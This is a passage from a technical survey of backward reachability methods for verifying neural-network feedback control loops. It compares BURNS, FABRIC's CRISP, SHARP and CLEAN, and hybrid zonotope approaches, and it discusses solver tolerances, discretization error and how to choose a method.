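None of the experiments by Rober, Akinwande, Sidrane and their colleagues varies plant slack and controller slack separately on the same nonlinear loop. The closest experiments do not fully separate the sources of error.

The double integrator has no plant error, so all its error comes from the controller's bounds and the boxes. Rober and colleagues tried to reduce the controller's part by dividing the region into a grid of 100 by 100 cells. They attribute the remaining error to the boxes, because a trajectory can pass through the computed box at every step without passing through the true set. But their algorithm uses the fine cells only for the state it is currently solving for. For the steps closer to the target, it uses one pair of affine bounds over each whole box, so some of the remaining error may still be controller error.

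On TORA, HyBReach-MILP and unrefined DRiPy both encode the network exactly, and HyBReach-MILP computed a slightly smaller set. Its plant bounds are more precise, but it also used control limits to narrow its domain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of plant error. Zhang and colleagues tested a ReLU controller and a tanh controller on the same Duffing oscillator, but the two networks differ in size, so any difference in error could have several causes.

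An analyst can run the missing test on a one-step problem, starting with the exact network encoding and the current plant bounds. The analyst first uses four times as many plant pieces, which reduces the slack about sixteenfold, so the amount the box shrinks is nearly all of the excess size caused by the original plant bounds. The analyst then returns to the original pieces and lets only the neurons' binary variables take values between 0 and 1. This program usually solves much faster, and the amount the box grows shows how much the exact encoding had tightened it. Finally, the analyst simulates states from the box computed with the finer plant bounds, where large empty regions suggest shape error. If relaxing the neurons barely changes the box, the analyst can leave them relaxed and use the saved time for more plant pieces or longer symbolic blocks.

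## Computing inner sets that guarantee the goal is reached

Loose bounds, which make an outer set too large, make an inner set too small. The system is still guaranteed to reach its goal from every state in the inner set, but that set may be empty.

### Every successor or some successor

A relaxed plant can still give an inner set, because the true successor of a state is always among the successors the relaxation allows. If all of these lie in the goal, the true successor does too. Requiring only at least one of them to lie in the goal gives an outer set instead.

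In the running example, take [0.5, 1] as the goal and bound the plant with four equal pieces over [−2, 3]:

| Condition | States that satisfy it | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| Some allowed successor is in the goal | [−1.415, −0.909] ∪ [1.5, 2.038] | 1.043 |
| The true successor is in the goal | [−1.414, −1] ∪ [1.618, 2] | 0.796 |
| Every allowed successor is in the goal | [−1.273, −1.051] ∪ [1.771, 1.933] | 0.384 |

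In *BURNS*, Sidrane and Tumova (2026) present what they believe is the first algorithm for inner backward sets of nonlinear neural feedback loops. Everett and colleagues had already treated linear plants. The soundness argument in the 2025 version of *BURNS* rests on a lemma that the exact backward set of the relaxed plant lies inside that of the true plant. The paper defines a backward set as the states whose successor lies in the goal. A state can have several successors under the relaxed plant, and the natural reading is that only one of them needs to lie in the goal. On that reading the lemma is false. For example, the relaxed plant allows the state −0.95 to have successors from 0.361 to 0.556, some of them in the goal, but its true successor, 0.451, is outside the goal.

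The proof works only if the goal is exactly the set of true successors of some set X. Every state in X then reaches the goal, so any subset of X is an inner set. To apply the lemma to a given goal, Sidrane and Tumova take X to be the true backward set. This is circular, because the relaxed plant in their program also covers states outside X.

The lemma would be true, with a one-line proof, if it required every successor to be in the goal. The same argument works over several steps, because the true trajectory is one of the allowed trajectories, so it ends in the goal if they all do. The program that BURNS solves does test every successor, so the method is sound even though the lemma is false as worded.

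*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* has the opposite slip. It defines predecessors by the "every successor" test for obstacles as well as goals, so a state that a disturbance might or might not push into an obstacle would count as safe. The program is again correct, because it searches for a disturbance that leads to the obstacle, and the later FABRIC paper defines the two kinds of predecessor separately. When checking such a method, it helps to read the program's constraints as well as the definitions.

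### How BURNS builds a set

BURNS works in four steps:

1. Sample states from the operating domain and simulate the true loop for k steps, until one sample, c, ends in the goal.
2. Find the state nearest to c from which the relaxed loop can end outside the goal.
3. Keep the ball around c that reaches as far as that state.
4. Repeat for more samples and take the union of the balls.

Step 2 is a MILP. Its unknowns are a starting state x, a final state y and a radius r:

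minimise r, subject to ‖x − c‖ ≤ r, y a k-step successor of x in the relaxed loop, and y not in the interior of the goal

Every allowed trajectory from a state closer to c than the smallest r ends inside the goal. Sidrane and Tumova took the idea from robustness tests for image classifiers, which look for the smallest change to an image that alters its label.

The network and plant constraints are the same as in BReach-MILP. The new constraint is that y lies outside the goal. If the goal is a polytope with faces aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ, then y is outside its interior when at least one of these inequalities fails or holds with equality:

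max(a₁·y − b₁, …, aₘ·y − bₘ) ≥ 0

The program encodes this maximum with one binary variable per face. Sidrane and Tumova measure distance in their experiment by the largest difference in any coordinate, which keeps the program linear. Each ball is then a cube, with the same width in every coordinate, so an analyst whose state mixes metres and radians should rescale the state first.

With the four plant pieces above, a sample at −1.2 gives the interval [−1.273, −1.127] and one at −1.1 gives [−1.149, −1.051]. Together, these intervals cover the whole left-hand part of the relaxed inner set. The true successor of a sample at 1.65 is 0.536, which is in the goal, but the relaxation also allows 0.4, so the radius is zero.

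The remedy is to bound the plant over a small box around the sample and keep the ball inside it. With the box [1.6, 1.7], the slack falls from 0.195 to about 0.001, and the ball around 1.65 becomes [1.619, 1.681], almost as large as it would be if the plant were represented exactly.

The operating domain needs more care here than with outer sets. Suppose the domain began at −1.35 and the sample were −1.3. Even with an exact plant, the program would find no failing state to the left, because it searches only inside the domain. It would return −1 as the nearest failing state, giving a radius of 0.3. The resulting ball, [−1.6, −1], contains −1.5, which moves to 1.125 and misses the goal. The analyst must therefore cut every ball off at the edge of the domain. Over several steps, the program must also count any trajectory that leaves the domain as a failure. Otherwise it would exclude that trajectory,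 and the starting state could pass the test without its real trajectory being checked. Sidrane and Tumova choose the domain from simulations and enlarge it if it does not contain the backward sets.

### Stopping the solver early

Sidrane and Tumova's proof assumes that the solver finds the smallest radius. If the solver stops early, it may not have found the closest state that can miss the goal, so the analyst must use its proven lower bound on the radius rather than the best solution found so far, as when minimising a coordinate of an outer set.

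In the running example with an exact plant, the failing states nearest to a sample at 1.8 lie just below 1.618 and just above 2. If the solver has found only the one near 2 when time runs out, its best radius is 0.2 and the ball is [1.6, 2]. This ball contains 1.6, which moves to 0.48 and misses the goal. If the solver has proven a lower bound of 0.15 by then, using that bound as the radius gives the ball [1.65, 1.95], and every state in it reaches the goal. However, the lower bound may still be zero when the solver stops.

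### The robot example

Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on a robot in the plane. A network with three layers of ten ReLUs chooses the heading, and the speed is constant. The goal is the rectangle [4, 6] × [6, 7], and they computed inner sets for seven steps with 5, 15 or 25 samples per step. (Their printed equations omit the robot's current position from its next position, which must be a slip.) They estimated how much of each true backward set the cubes cover, using 10,000 random states per step:

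| Samples per step | Coverage at step 1 | At step 4 | At step 7 | All steps together | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 23% | 34% | 59% | 3.1 |
| 15 | 85% | 75% | 64% | 88% | 8.5 |
| 25 | 96% | 81% | 80% | 94% | 13.2 |

The last step took more than half the total time because its program contains seven copies of the network and plant. Sidrane and Tumova call this growth the method's main limitation and suggest hybrid-symbolic computation as a remedy.

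They attribute the falling coverage to accumulated error in the plant's bounds. But they set the relative tolerance for those bounds to one in a million, so this error should be tiny even after seven steps. A more likely cause is that the true sets become harder to fill with a fixed number of squares.

To prove that a starting region reaches the goal, BURNS checks that the union of cubes covers the region by solving another MILP, which searches for a state in the region outside every cube. With 15 samples per step, the MILP has 420 binary variables, but each check finished in under a tenth of a second. The MILP treats a cube's surface as outside the cube, so neighbouring cubes have to overlap. Because the union includes cubes from all seven steps, a successful check shows that every starting state reaches the goal, though perhaps at different steps.

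With 15 or 25 samples, BURNS proved that the system reaches the goal from the starting region [−1.5, −1] × [4.1, 4.6]. It could not prove this for [−2.25, −1.75] × [3.5, 4], and the paper labels that region unsafe. The failed check doesn't show that the region is unsafe, but a simulation that starts there and never enters the goal would.

### Proposing a box and certifying it

In their FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues instead start with an outer set, propose a box inside it, and run a forward analysis from the box. The computed forward set contains every allowed successor of every state in the box, so if it lies in the goal, the box is an inner set. This applies the "every successor" test to the whole box at once.

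The certificate doesn't depend on how the analyst found the box, so the inner set would be valid even if the outer set were wrong. The earlier doubt about DRiPy's refined boxes over several steps therefore doesn't apply to inner sets certified this way.

The forward analysis also needs plant bounds only where the box's trajectories go. In the running example, one plant piece over [−1.412, −1.019] is enough to certify that whole interval, which is 95% of the left-hand part of the exact set. BURNS covered only 54% of that part with four pieces over the full domain.

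Akinwande and colleagues propose boxes in three ways.

SHARP keeps the centre of the outer box fixed and shrinks each side by its own factor until the forward analysis succeeds. It searches for the largest factors with a method based on golden-section search, which narrows down an optimum by repeated trials. Each trial needs a forward analysis. The centre must also be a state that reaches the goal. In the running example, the outer box [−1.5, 2.125] has its centre at 0.3125, which does not reach the goal, so SHARP would find no inner set.

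CRISP samples the outer set and keeps the states that reach the goal. It then finds a large box inside the convex hull of those states and tries to certify it. This needs fewer forward analyses, and the box can be anywhere in the outer set. But if the true set has a gap, the hull covers it. In the running example, the box would be nearly all of [−1.414, 2], and CRISP would fail to certify it.

CLEAN keeps the sampled states that miss the goal and searches for a large box that contains none of them. If there is a gap in the set of states that reach the goal, the box can therefore lie on one side of it. The MILP uses binary variables to encode the direction in which the box avoids each failing sample, so it grows with both the number of samples and the state dimension.

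If a box from CRISP or CLEAN fails the forward check, it becomes the next outer set and the method runs again, up to ten times. Rerunning it doesn't help CRISP with the gap above, because the next samples have almost the same hull, but splitting the outer set first does help.

CRISP and CLEAN maximise the sum of the box's half-widths rather than its volume. This can favour thin boxes. In a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3), the box with the largest sum has height 3 and width 0, so its area is zero. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths would avoid this, but Akinwande and colleagues chose the plain sum because it generally takes less computation.

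### How the methods compare

Akinwande and colleagues computed inner sets five steps back from the goal on the three benchmarks they had used for DRiPy. The table gives each set's volume, with the computing time in brackets:

| Benchmark and controller | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 0.00064 (33 s) | 0.000019 (7 s) | 0.00038 (9 s) | 0.0000024 (7 s) |
| TORA, medium | 0.00064 (33 s) | 0.000019 (7 s) | 0.00038 (9 s) | 0.0000024 (7 s) |
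| TORA, large | 0.00047 (66 s) | 0.000077 (11 s) | 0.00038 (14 s) | 0.0000024 (10 s) |
| Unicycle, small | None (606 s) | 0.0059 (158 s) | 0.019 (137 s) | 0.017 (50 s) |
| Unicycle, medium | None (1,524 s) | 0.0059 (126 s) | 0.034 (117 s) | 0.015 (36 s) |
| Unicycle, large | None (1,001 s) | 0.0059 (219 s) | 0.0086 (191 s) | 0.016 (73 s) |
| Attitude, small | None (558 s) | 0.00013 (18,041 s) | 0.00069 (5,297 s) | 0.00041 (13,828 s) |
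| Attitude, medium | Failed | 0.00013 (18,528 s) | 0.00067 (5,724 s) | 0.00045 (14,280 s) |
| Attitude, large | Failed | 0.00013 (17,834 s) | 0.00068 (5,401 s) | 0.00041 (13,455 s) |

BURNS found the largest sets on TORA, with 1.2 to 1.7 times the volume of CRISP's, but took about four times as long. It returned nothing usable on the other two systems. CRISP was the best of the new methods in every case but one. On the attitude system, CRISP took about an hour and a half and SHARP took about five hours.

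CRISP's boxes are wider than these volumes suggest, averaging about 22% of the goal's width on TORA, 30 to 43% on the unicycle and 30% on the attitude system. Boxes of this size can still be useful. When Akinwande and colleagues used CRISP for the last three steps of a unicycle proof and forward analysis for the rest, the proof took between a seventh and a quarter as long as with forward analysis alone. On the attitude system, the combination was slower.

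The comparison is weaker evidence against BURNS than it looks, because Akinwande and colleagues wrote their own implementation of BURNS from the paper. They also report the best of ten attempts, which seems to mean a single cube, while Sidrane and Tumova take the union of many. On the attitude system, they gave BURNS the same coarser plant bounds as HyBReach-MILP, and coarser bounds make an inner set smaller. The published BURNS results for the small and medium TORA controllers are identical to the hundredth of a second, which suggests a copying error.

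BURNS failed on the attitude system largely because of how it sampled. It drew up to 50 million states from the whole six-dimensional domain. If the true backward set were as large as the goal, about 84 of these would fall inside it, but probably none would fall inside a set the size of CRISP's box. CRISP avoids this problem by sampling from the outer set. BURNS could do the same, though nobody has tested this.

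The paper doesn't explain why BURNS returned a radius of zero on the unicycle. The relaxed plant may have allowed the samples themselves to miss the goal, or the solver may have stopped while its lower bound was still zero. Bounding the plant near each sample would help in the first case, and more computing time would help in the second.

### Inner sets when some of the input is free

In their December 2025 paper on goal-reaching control, Zhang and colleagues compute inner sets for a loop in which a second input u corrects the network's output:

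next state = f(x) + Cπ(x) + Bu

Each state in Zhang and colleagues' inner set has some correction that leads to the goal whatever the linearisation error is, so the set is an inner set of a backreachable set. If the only allowed correction is zero, it becomes an inner set for the network alone, although they don't test this case.

They represent the network exactly, as a union of constrained zonotopes, with one for each combination of active and inactive neurons that can occur. To find an inner set, they first compute an outer set and draw a box around it. They then linearise f at the centre of the box and shrink the goal by the linearisation error, as Xu and colleagues do. The inner set is the exact backward set of the smaller goal under the linearised loop, restricted to the box.

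The number of zonotopes can grow quickly with each backward step. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only a well-spread selection of them. This is safe for an inner set, since dropping zonotopes only makes it smaller, but it would invalidate an outer set.

The paper's example is a car that moves 0.1 units per step, with a controller of two five-neuron layers. All the starting states sampled from the three-step inner set reached the goal when simulated with the computed corrections. In a ten-step example, the car reached the goal with corrections and missed it without them. The printed starting position for this run must be wrong, because it is 1.9 units from the goal and the car can travel only one unit in ten steps. The paper gives no run times, so it is unclear how the method's speed would compare with that of CRISP or BURNS.

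### How plant slack shrinks an inner set

Shrinking the goal by the plant's error can leave the inner set empty. If the error is at most e in either direction, a goal of width w shrinks to w − 2e, so nothing remains once e exceeds half of w. In a system with several state variables, the inner set is empty if this happens in any one coordinate.

In the running example, the goal has width 0.5. We can apply Zhang and colleagues' method to the right-hand piece of the backward set, with no correction allowed, using the outer boxes from the earlier refinement:

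| Outer box | Error in either direction | Inner set |
|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 2.125] | 0.330 | Empty |
| [1.269, 2.125] | 0.092 | [1.697, 1.962] |
| [1.544, 2.038] | 0.031 | [1.653, 1.993] |
| Exact set | 0 | [1.618, 2] |

The first box gives an empty inner set, but one round of refinement recovers most of the true set. A tighter outer set is therefore worth computing even when the analyst only needs an inner one. Disconnected sets need splitting first. A single box around both pieces, [−1.5, 2.125], has an error of 1.643 and also gives an empty inner set.

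Over several steps, each inner set becomes the next goal and loses width again. If the closed-loop map has a constant slope m and the total slack per step is s, the widths follow

wₖ = (wₖ₋₁ − s)/m

Starting from a goal of width 1 with a slack of 0.1 per step:

| Slope | Inner width after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | True width after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 25.8 | 32 |
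| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.04 | Empty | 0.03 |

A controller that brings states closer together makes inner sets easier to compute, because the backward set grows faster than the slack can shrink it. With a slope of 2, the inner set is empty by the fourth step, although the true set is never empty.

If the result is empty, the analyst can't tell whether the bounds are too loose or no state reaches the goal. Simulation can rule out the second possibility but not confirm it. If even one sampled state reaches the goal, the true set is not empty, and the analyst can bound the plant more tightly around that state and try again.

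## Checking a claimed result and deciding whether the method fits

Papers usually report a backward set as a box, with its volume and the run time. These don't show whether the domain was too small, the solver stopped early or the model differed from the real system. The checks below follow the order in which these problems arise in an analysis.

### The operating domain

The first check is whether the domain includes the starting region. The printed unicycle domain excludes the car's starting speed of about 1.5, so a direct safety check would pass for any controller. The misprint is probably in the domain rather than the starting speed, because Akinwande and colleagues give the same starting speed in their September 2026 paper and the printed obstacle covers speeds up to 2. It is worth looking up the domain in the code before relying on the result. The problem is less likely to affect the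 FABRIC proofs, since they compare the backward sets with a forward set at step 47, when the car may have slowed to below 1.

A domain that contains the starting region can still be too small, because a trajectory may leave the domain and come back. Suppose we shrink the running example's domain to [−2, 1.5]. The state −1.9 moves to 1.805, outside the domain, and then to 0.727, inside the target. The backward computation excludes 1.805, so it finds no state that reaches the target in exactly two steps.

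The original domain, [−2, 3], doesn't have this problem. The closed loop maps its negative part into [0, 2] and its positive part into [−0.125, 3], so no trajectory that starts inside ever leaves. For a larger system, computing one forward step from the whole domain may prove the same thing. If that fails, a forward run from the starting region may still show that trajectories stay inside the domain up to the horizon. This can work even when the forward sets are too loose to prove that the system avoids the obstacle.

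State limits also need care because Rober and colleagues enforce them by clipping, which moves any next state beyond a limit back to the limit. Clipping is a good model of a speed limiter but a poor model of a position limit, since a real car can drive past the edge of the map.

### Solver bounds and tolerances

Each reported side of a box should be the solver's proven bound, not the best solution found, even for a run marked "optimal". Solvers usually stop when the two values agree to within a small tolerance, often 0.01%, which is 0.1 for a coordinate near 1,000. The FABRIC experiments report proven bounds throughout. Radii from an inner-set computation that was stopped early need the same check.

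Solvers also accept solutions that violate a constraint, typically by up to about a millionth. This tolerance admits extra trajectories, which can only enlarge an outer set or shrink an inner one. Rounding errors in the proven bound are more dangerous because they can cut off a real state. The analyst should therefore move each side of an outer box outward, and each side of an inner box inward, by a margin well above the solver's tolerance.

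The network in the proof may also differ slightly from the one on the vehicle. To compare tools, Akinwande and colleagues converted controllers to another file format and checked that the outputs agreed to within 0.0001. This agreement is close enough for a benchmark, but a safety proof should include the difference as a disturbance. In a loop with a slope of 0.5, an error of 0.0001 in each next state can grow to 0.0062 over five backward steps. Agreement on test inputs doesn't bound the difference over the whole domain.

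### Does the discrete model match the plant?

Most of the backward methods above analyse a discrete-time model. This model often comes from forward Euler integration, which updates the state by adding the current rate of change times the time step. The TORA benchmark shows how much this approximation can distort a plant's dynamics.

TORA's first two state variables are the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂. Apart from a small coupling term, 0.1·sin x₃, they circle the origin at a constant distance. An Euler step of length δ changes that distance:

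(x₁ + δx₂)² + (x₂ − δx₁)² = (1 + δ²)(x₁² + x₂²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance by √(1 + δ²). The controller can affect the cart only through the coupling term, which changes the distance by at most 0.1δ per step.

| Time step | Number of steps | Growth in distance from Euler's rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.10 times |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.05 times |
| 1 | 20 | 1,024 times |

Akinwande and colleagues use a time step of 0.5 for two TORA problems in which the cart has to reach a goal. Every point of the goal is within 0.93 of the origin. Under any controller, the cart misses the goal at steps 0 and 1, and from step 2 onward its distance from the origin is at least 0.97 and growing. The goal is therefore unreachable in the discrete model, and the paper lists both properties as false. In the continuous plant, however, a cart that starts in the middle of the starting region comes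 within 0.01 of the goal after five seconds, even without the coupling term.

For a third TORA problem, the paper prints a step size of 1 and requires every coordinate of the cart's state to stay between −2 and 2 for 20 steps. With that step size, the state would be at least 3.6 from the origin after five steps, but the farthest corner of the safe square is only 2.83 away. No controller could satisfy the property, yet the paper reports that five tools proved it. The printed step size is presumably a mistake. A step size of 0.1, as in the FABRIC experiments, would avoid the contradiction.

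To cover the real plant at the sampling times, the analyst can add the Euler discretization error to the model as a disturbance. Over a step of length δ, the position error is at most δ²/2 times the largest acceleration. If the unicycle's acceleration, including the effect of turning, is at most 2 units per second squared, a step of 0.2 seconds gives an error of up to 0.04. This is significant because the obstacle extends only 0.2 from its centre. The benchmark's disturbance is 0.0001 and affects only the speed.

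Ruling out collisions between samples requires a separate argument. Rober and colleagues' nonlinear ground robot can move about 1.41 units in one step, and its obstacle is 2 units wide, so the robot could cut across a corner of the obstacle between two samples that both lie outside it. Every point on the path between samples is within 0.71 units of one end, so the analyst can enlarge the obstacle by 0.71 units on each side and compute the backward sets from that. If the robot avoids the larger obstacle at every sample, it also avoids the original one between samples. The published sets don't provide this guarantee because they start from the original obstacle.

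The controller's input may also differ from what the method assumes. Rober (2025), in *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, points out that existing methods typically assume a controller that reads the full state, while real robots often have separate modules for estimation and planning. If the estimation error has a known limit, a MILP can model the network's input as x + e instead of x, where e is any error within that limit. This adds one continuous variable per state coordinate, but the neuron bounds must cover the wider range of inputs. A planner that solves an optimisation problem at every step is much harder to include, and Rober says existing methods cannot handle one.

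### Every step up to the horizon

An avoidance proof needs the backward set for every step. In the running example, the starting region [1.7, 1.8] enters the target after one step. That region doesn't overlap the backward set for exactly three steps, [2.733, 2.818], so an analyst who checked only that set would wrongly call the region safe. Similarly, a symbolic computation for step five doesn't cover steps one to four, which need their own programs.

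When a proof combines forward and backward sets, the condition it must meet is easy to misread. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* requires the two to be disjoint at all time steps, but doesn't specify which forward set to compare with which backward set. The later FABRIC version does. With F forward steps and B backward steps, the forward sets for steps 0 to F must not intersect the obstacle, and the forward set at step F must also not intersect any of the backward sets for 1 to B steps. In the unicycle proof, F is 47 and B is 3. Comparing the forward set at step 47 with only the three-step backward set would rule out a collision at step 50 but leave steps 48 and 49 unchecked.

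A finite computation can sometimes cover an unlimited horizon. Rober and colleagues prove that if the outer set for one step lies inside the true set for a step closer to the target, the sets for those two steps and the steps between them together contain all backward sets further back in time. The true sets are usually unknown, apart from the target. The argument also works with two computed boxes in a concrete computation, where each box is computed from the previous one. It can fail for symbolic boxes because a box need not contain every predecessor of the box one step closer to the target. In the running example, the concrete boxes keep growing, from [−1.414, 2] to [−2, 2.562] to [−2, 2.818], so the rule never applies.

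### What simulation can and cannot show

One simulated counterexample refutes an outer or inner set, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the set is correct. If we simulate N states drawn uniformly from the domain and find no error, we can say with 95% confidence that the states missing from the outer set fill at most about 3/N of the domain. With 50,000 samples, the number Rober and colleagues used to estimate their true sets, this limit is 0.006%. In a 12 by 12 square, that is a patch about 0.09 units on a side, which could still contain a starting state that leads to a collision. In the attitude benchmark's six-dimensional domain, the same fraction has a volume of 36, more than 80,000 times that of the target.

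The test is stronger if the analyst samples just outside the box, where solver and rounding errors are most likely to show up, and uses an optimiser to search for trajectories that end near the target. Simulating the original differential equation with an accurate integrator also helps, because the test then covers the discrete model.

Some methods build sets from simulations. Rober describes an early version that took 0.33 seconds, while a guaranteed symbolic computation took 31.8 seconds. The results look similar, but the simulation-based sets may miss trajectories. Rober intends them for training controllers, with a sound verification afterwards.

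### Choosing a backward method

Besides the property, the choice depends mainly on the plant, the activation function and the number of state variables:

| Problem | Method to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, linear plant, ReLU network | Exact hybrid zonotopes | Safety checks slow down as steps accumulate |
| Avoidance, linear plant, tanh or sigmoid network | HyBReach-LP | Affine bounds on the network can be loose |
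| Avoidance, small nonlinear plant, smooth activations or a disconnected set | BReachNonlin-HZ | Published tests cover only one plant, with two state variables |
| Avoidance, small nonlinear plant, ReLU network, tight control limits | BReach-MILP | Often times out on larger systems |
| Avoidance, four to six state variables, ReLU network | DRiPy | Needs a separate domain for each step |
| Reaching a goal, up to four state variables, simple nonlinear terms | BURNS | Samples rarely hit small sets |
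| Reaching a goal, four to six state variables | CRISP | Returns a single, often small, box |

Both hybrid zonotope methods are by Zhang and colleagues. BURNS, by Sidrane and Tumova, is for discrete-time loops, so its goal-reaching proofs need the same check of the plant model as avoidance proofs do.

Smooth activations (sigmoid and tanh) ruled out the two standard MILP-based tools on seven of the twelve problems in Akinwande and colleagues' September tests.

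A large ReLU network can be manageable if few of its neurons can switch between active and inactive over the region being analyzed. In a forward analysis of the unicycle from a small starting region, only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons could switch. A backward analysis over the whole operating domain may leave the state of many more neurons undecided.

A simple physical bound is worth trying before any of these methods. In an emergency-braking problem with a network that reads images, Akinwande and colleagues first looked for states from which drag alone would stop the car in time. Those states are safe for any controller, and finding them requires no analysis of the network.

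### Plants that multiply their control inputs

DRiPy assumes that the next state is x + (F(x) + π(x) + ε)δ, so the control input is added to a nonlinear function of the state. Rober and colleagues' nonlinear ground robot doesn't have this form, because its plant multiplies the commanded speed v by the cosine of the commanded heading θ.

One solution is to use the network's output variables in the MILP directly as v and θ in the plant's enclosure. This requires bounds on those outputs, as BReach-MILP does, and so loses one of DRiPy's advantages.

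The other solution is to add v and θ to the state and split each time step in two. In the first half, the model stores the network's commands and leaves the position unchanged. In the second, it moves the robot using the stored commands. Each half has the required form, but the model now has four state variables instead of two, and the program has twice as many steps. Without the split, the robot would move according to the previous step's commands, so the proof would be about a different system.

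### When a few backward steps save time

The FABRIC experiments compared a mix of forward and backward steps with the forward-only method that Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures*, developed. The ranges cover three controller sizes, with times in seconds:

| System | Forward and backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
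|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 and 5 | 2.0–3.3 | 10–17 | 6.4–8.9 |
| Unicycle | 47 and 3 | 1,158–2,928 | 261–385 | 260–409 |
| Attitude | 8 and 2 | 5,823–7,223 | 7,350–10,659 | 3,459–4,182 |

For a single property, FABRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster on the unicycle and 2.7 to 5.5 times slower on TORA. On the attitude system, it was about 1.7 times faster for avoidance and 1.2 to 1.5 times slower for reaching the goal.

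These ratios overstate FABRIC's speed if the analyst needs to check both properties. One forward run can check both, while FABRIC needs an inner set for the goal and an outer set for the obstacle. Adding the two FABRIC times reduces its speed advantage on the unicycle to a factor of 2.2 to 3.7. On the attitude system, the two runs together take 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as forward analysis, and on TORA about eight times as long. These totals are somewhat too high, however, because both runs repeat the same forward steps, which an analyst could compute once.

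It's also unclear how much of the unicycle gain comes from the backward steps. FABRIC's forward part used four symbolic blocks of ten steps and a final block of seven. If the forward-only runs used blocks of ten throughout, the shorter final block could explain some of the gain. A forward-only run with four blocks of ten steps, then one of seven and one of three, would test this.

Forward tools have since become much faster. On the competition's versions of these systems, CLIPPER verified the unicycle in 79 seconds, OvertPoly took 3,941, and CORA took 13. CLIPPER verified the attitude system in 3.5 seconds. These times aren't directly comparable with those in the FABRIC experiments because the controllers and specifications differ. Even so, an analyst should now try one of the faster tools before adding backward steps. Nobody has reported a test of FABRIC with CLIPPER as its forward part.

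Forward tools are also the more practical choice for continuous-time plants and for systems with more than six state variables. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools for continuous and hybrid plants (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach), and all four work forward. In discrete time, CLIPPER computed forward sets for an aircraft with twelve state variables in 15 seconds, but neither CLIPPER nor the tools it was compared with could verify a quadrotor with twelve.

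For long horizons, Rober's CARV refines forward sets only where they conflict with a safety constraint. It verified a nonlinear quadrotor with six state variables in 32 seconds. A method that refined on a fixed schedule took 35 seconds and failed to prove safety.

Backward analysis is most useful when the controller sends nearby starting states around opposite sides of an obstacle. For Rober and colleagues' linear ground robot, the backward proof succeeded in 2 seconds, while the forward attempt took 0.5 seconds and failed. Splitting the starting region could help the forward tool, but the split would have to follow the exact boundary between states that lead the robot above the obstacle and states that lead it below. Rober and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice.
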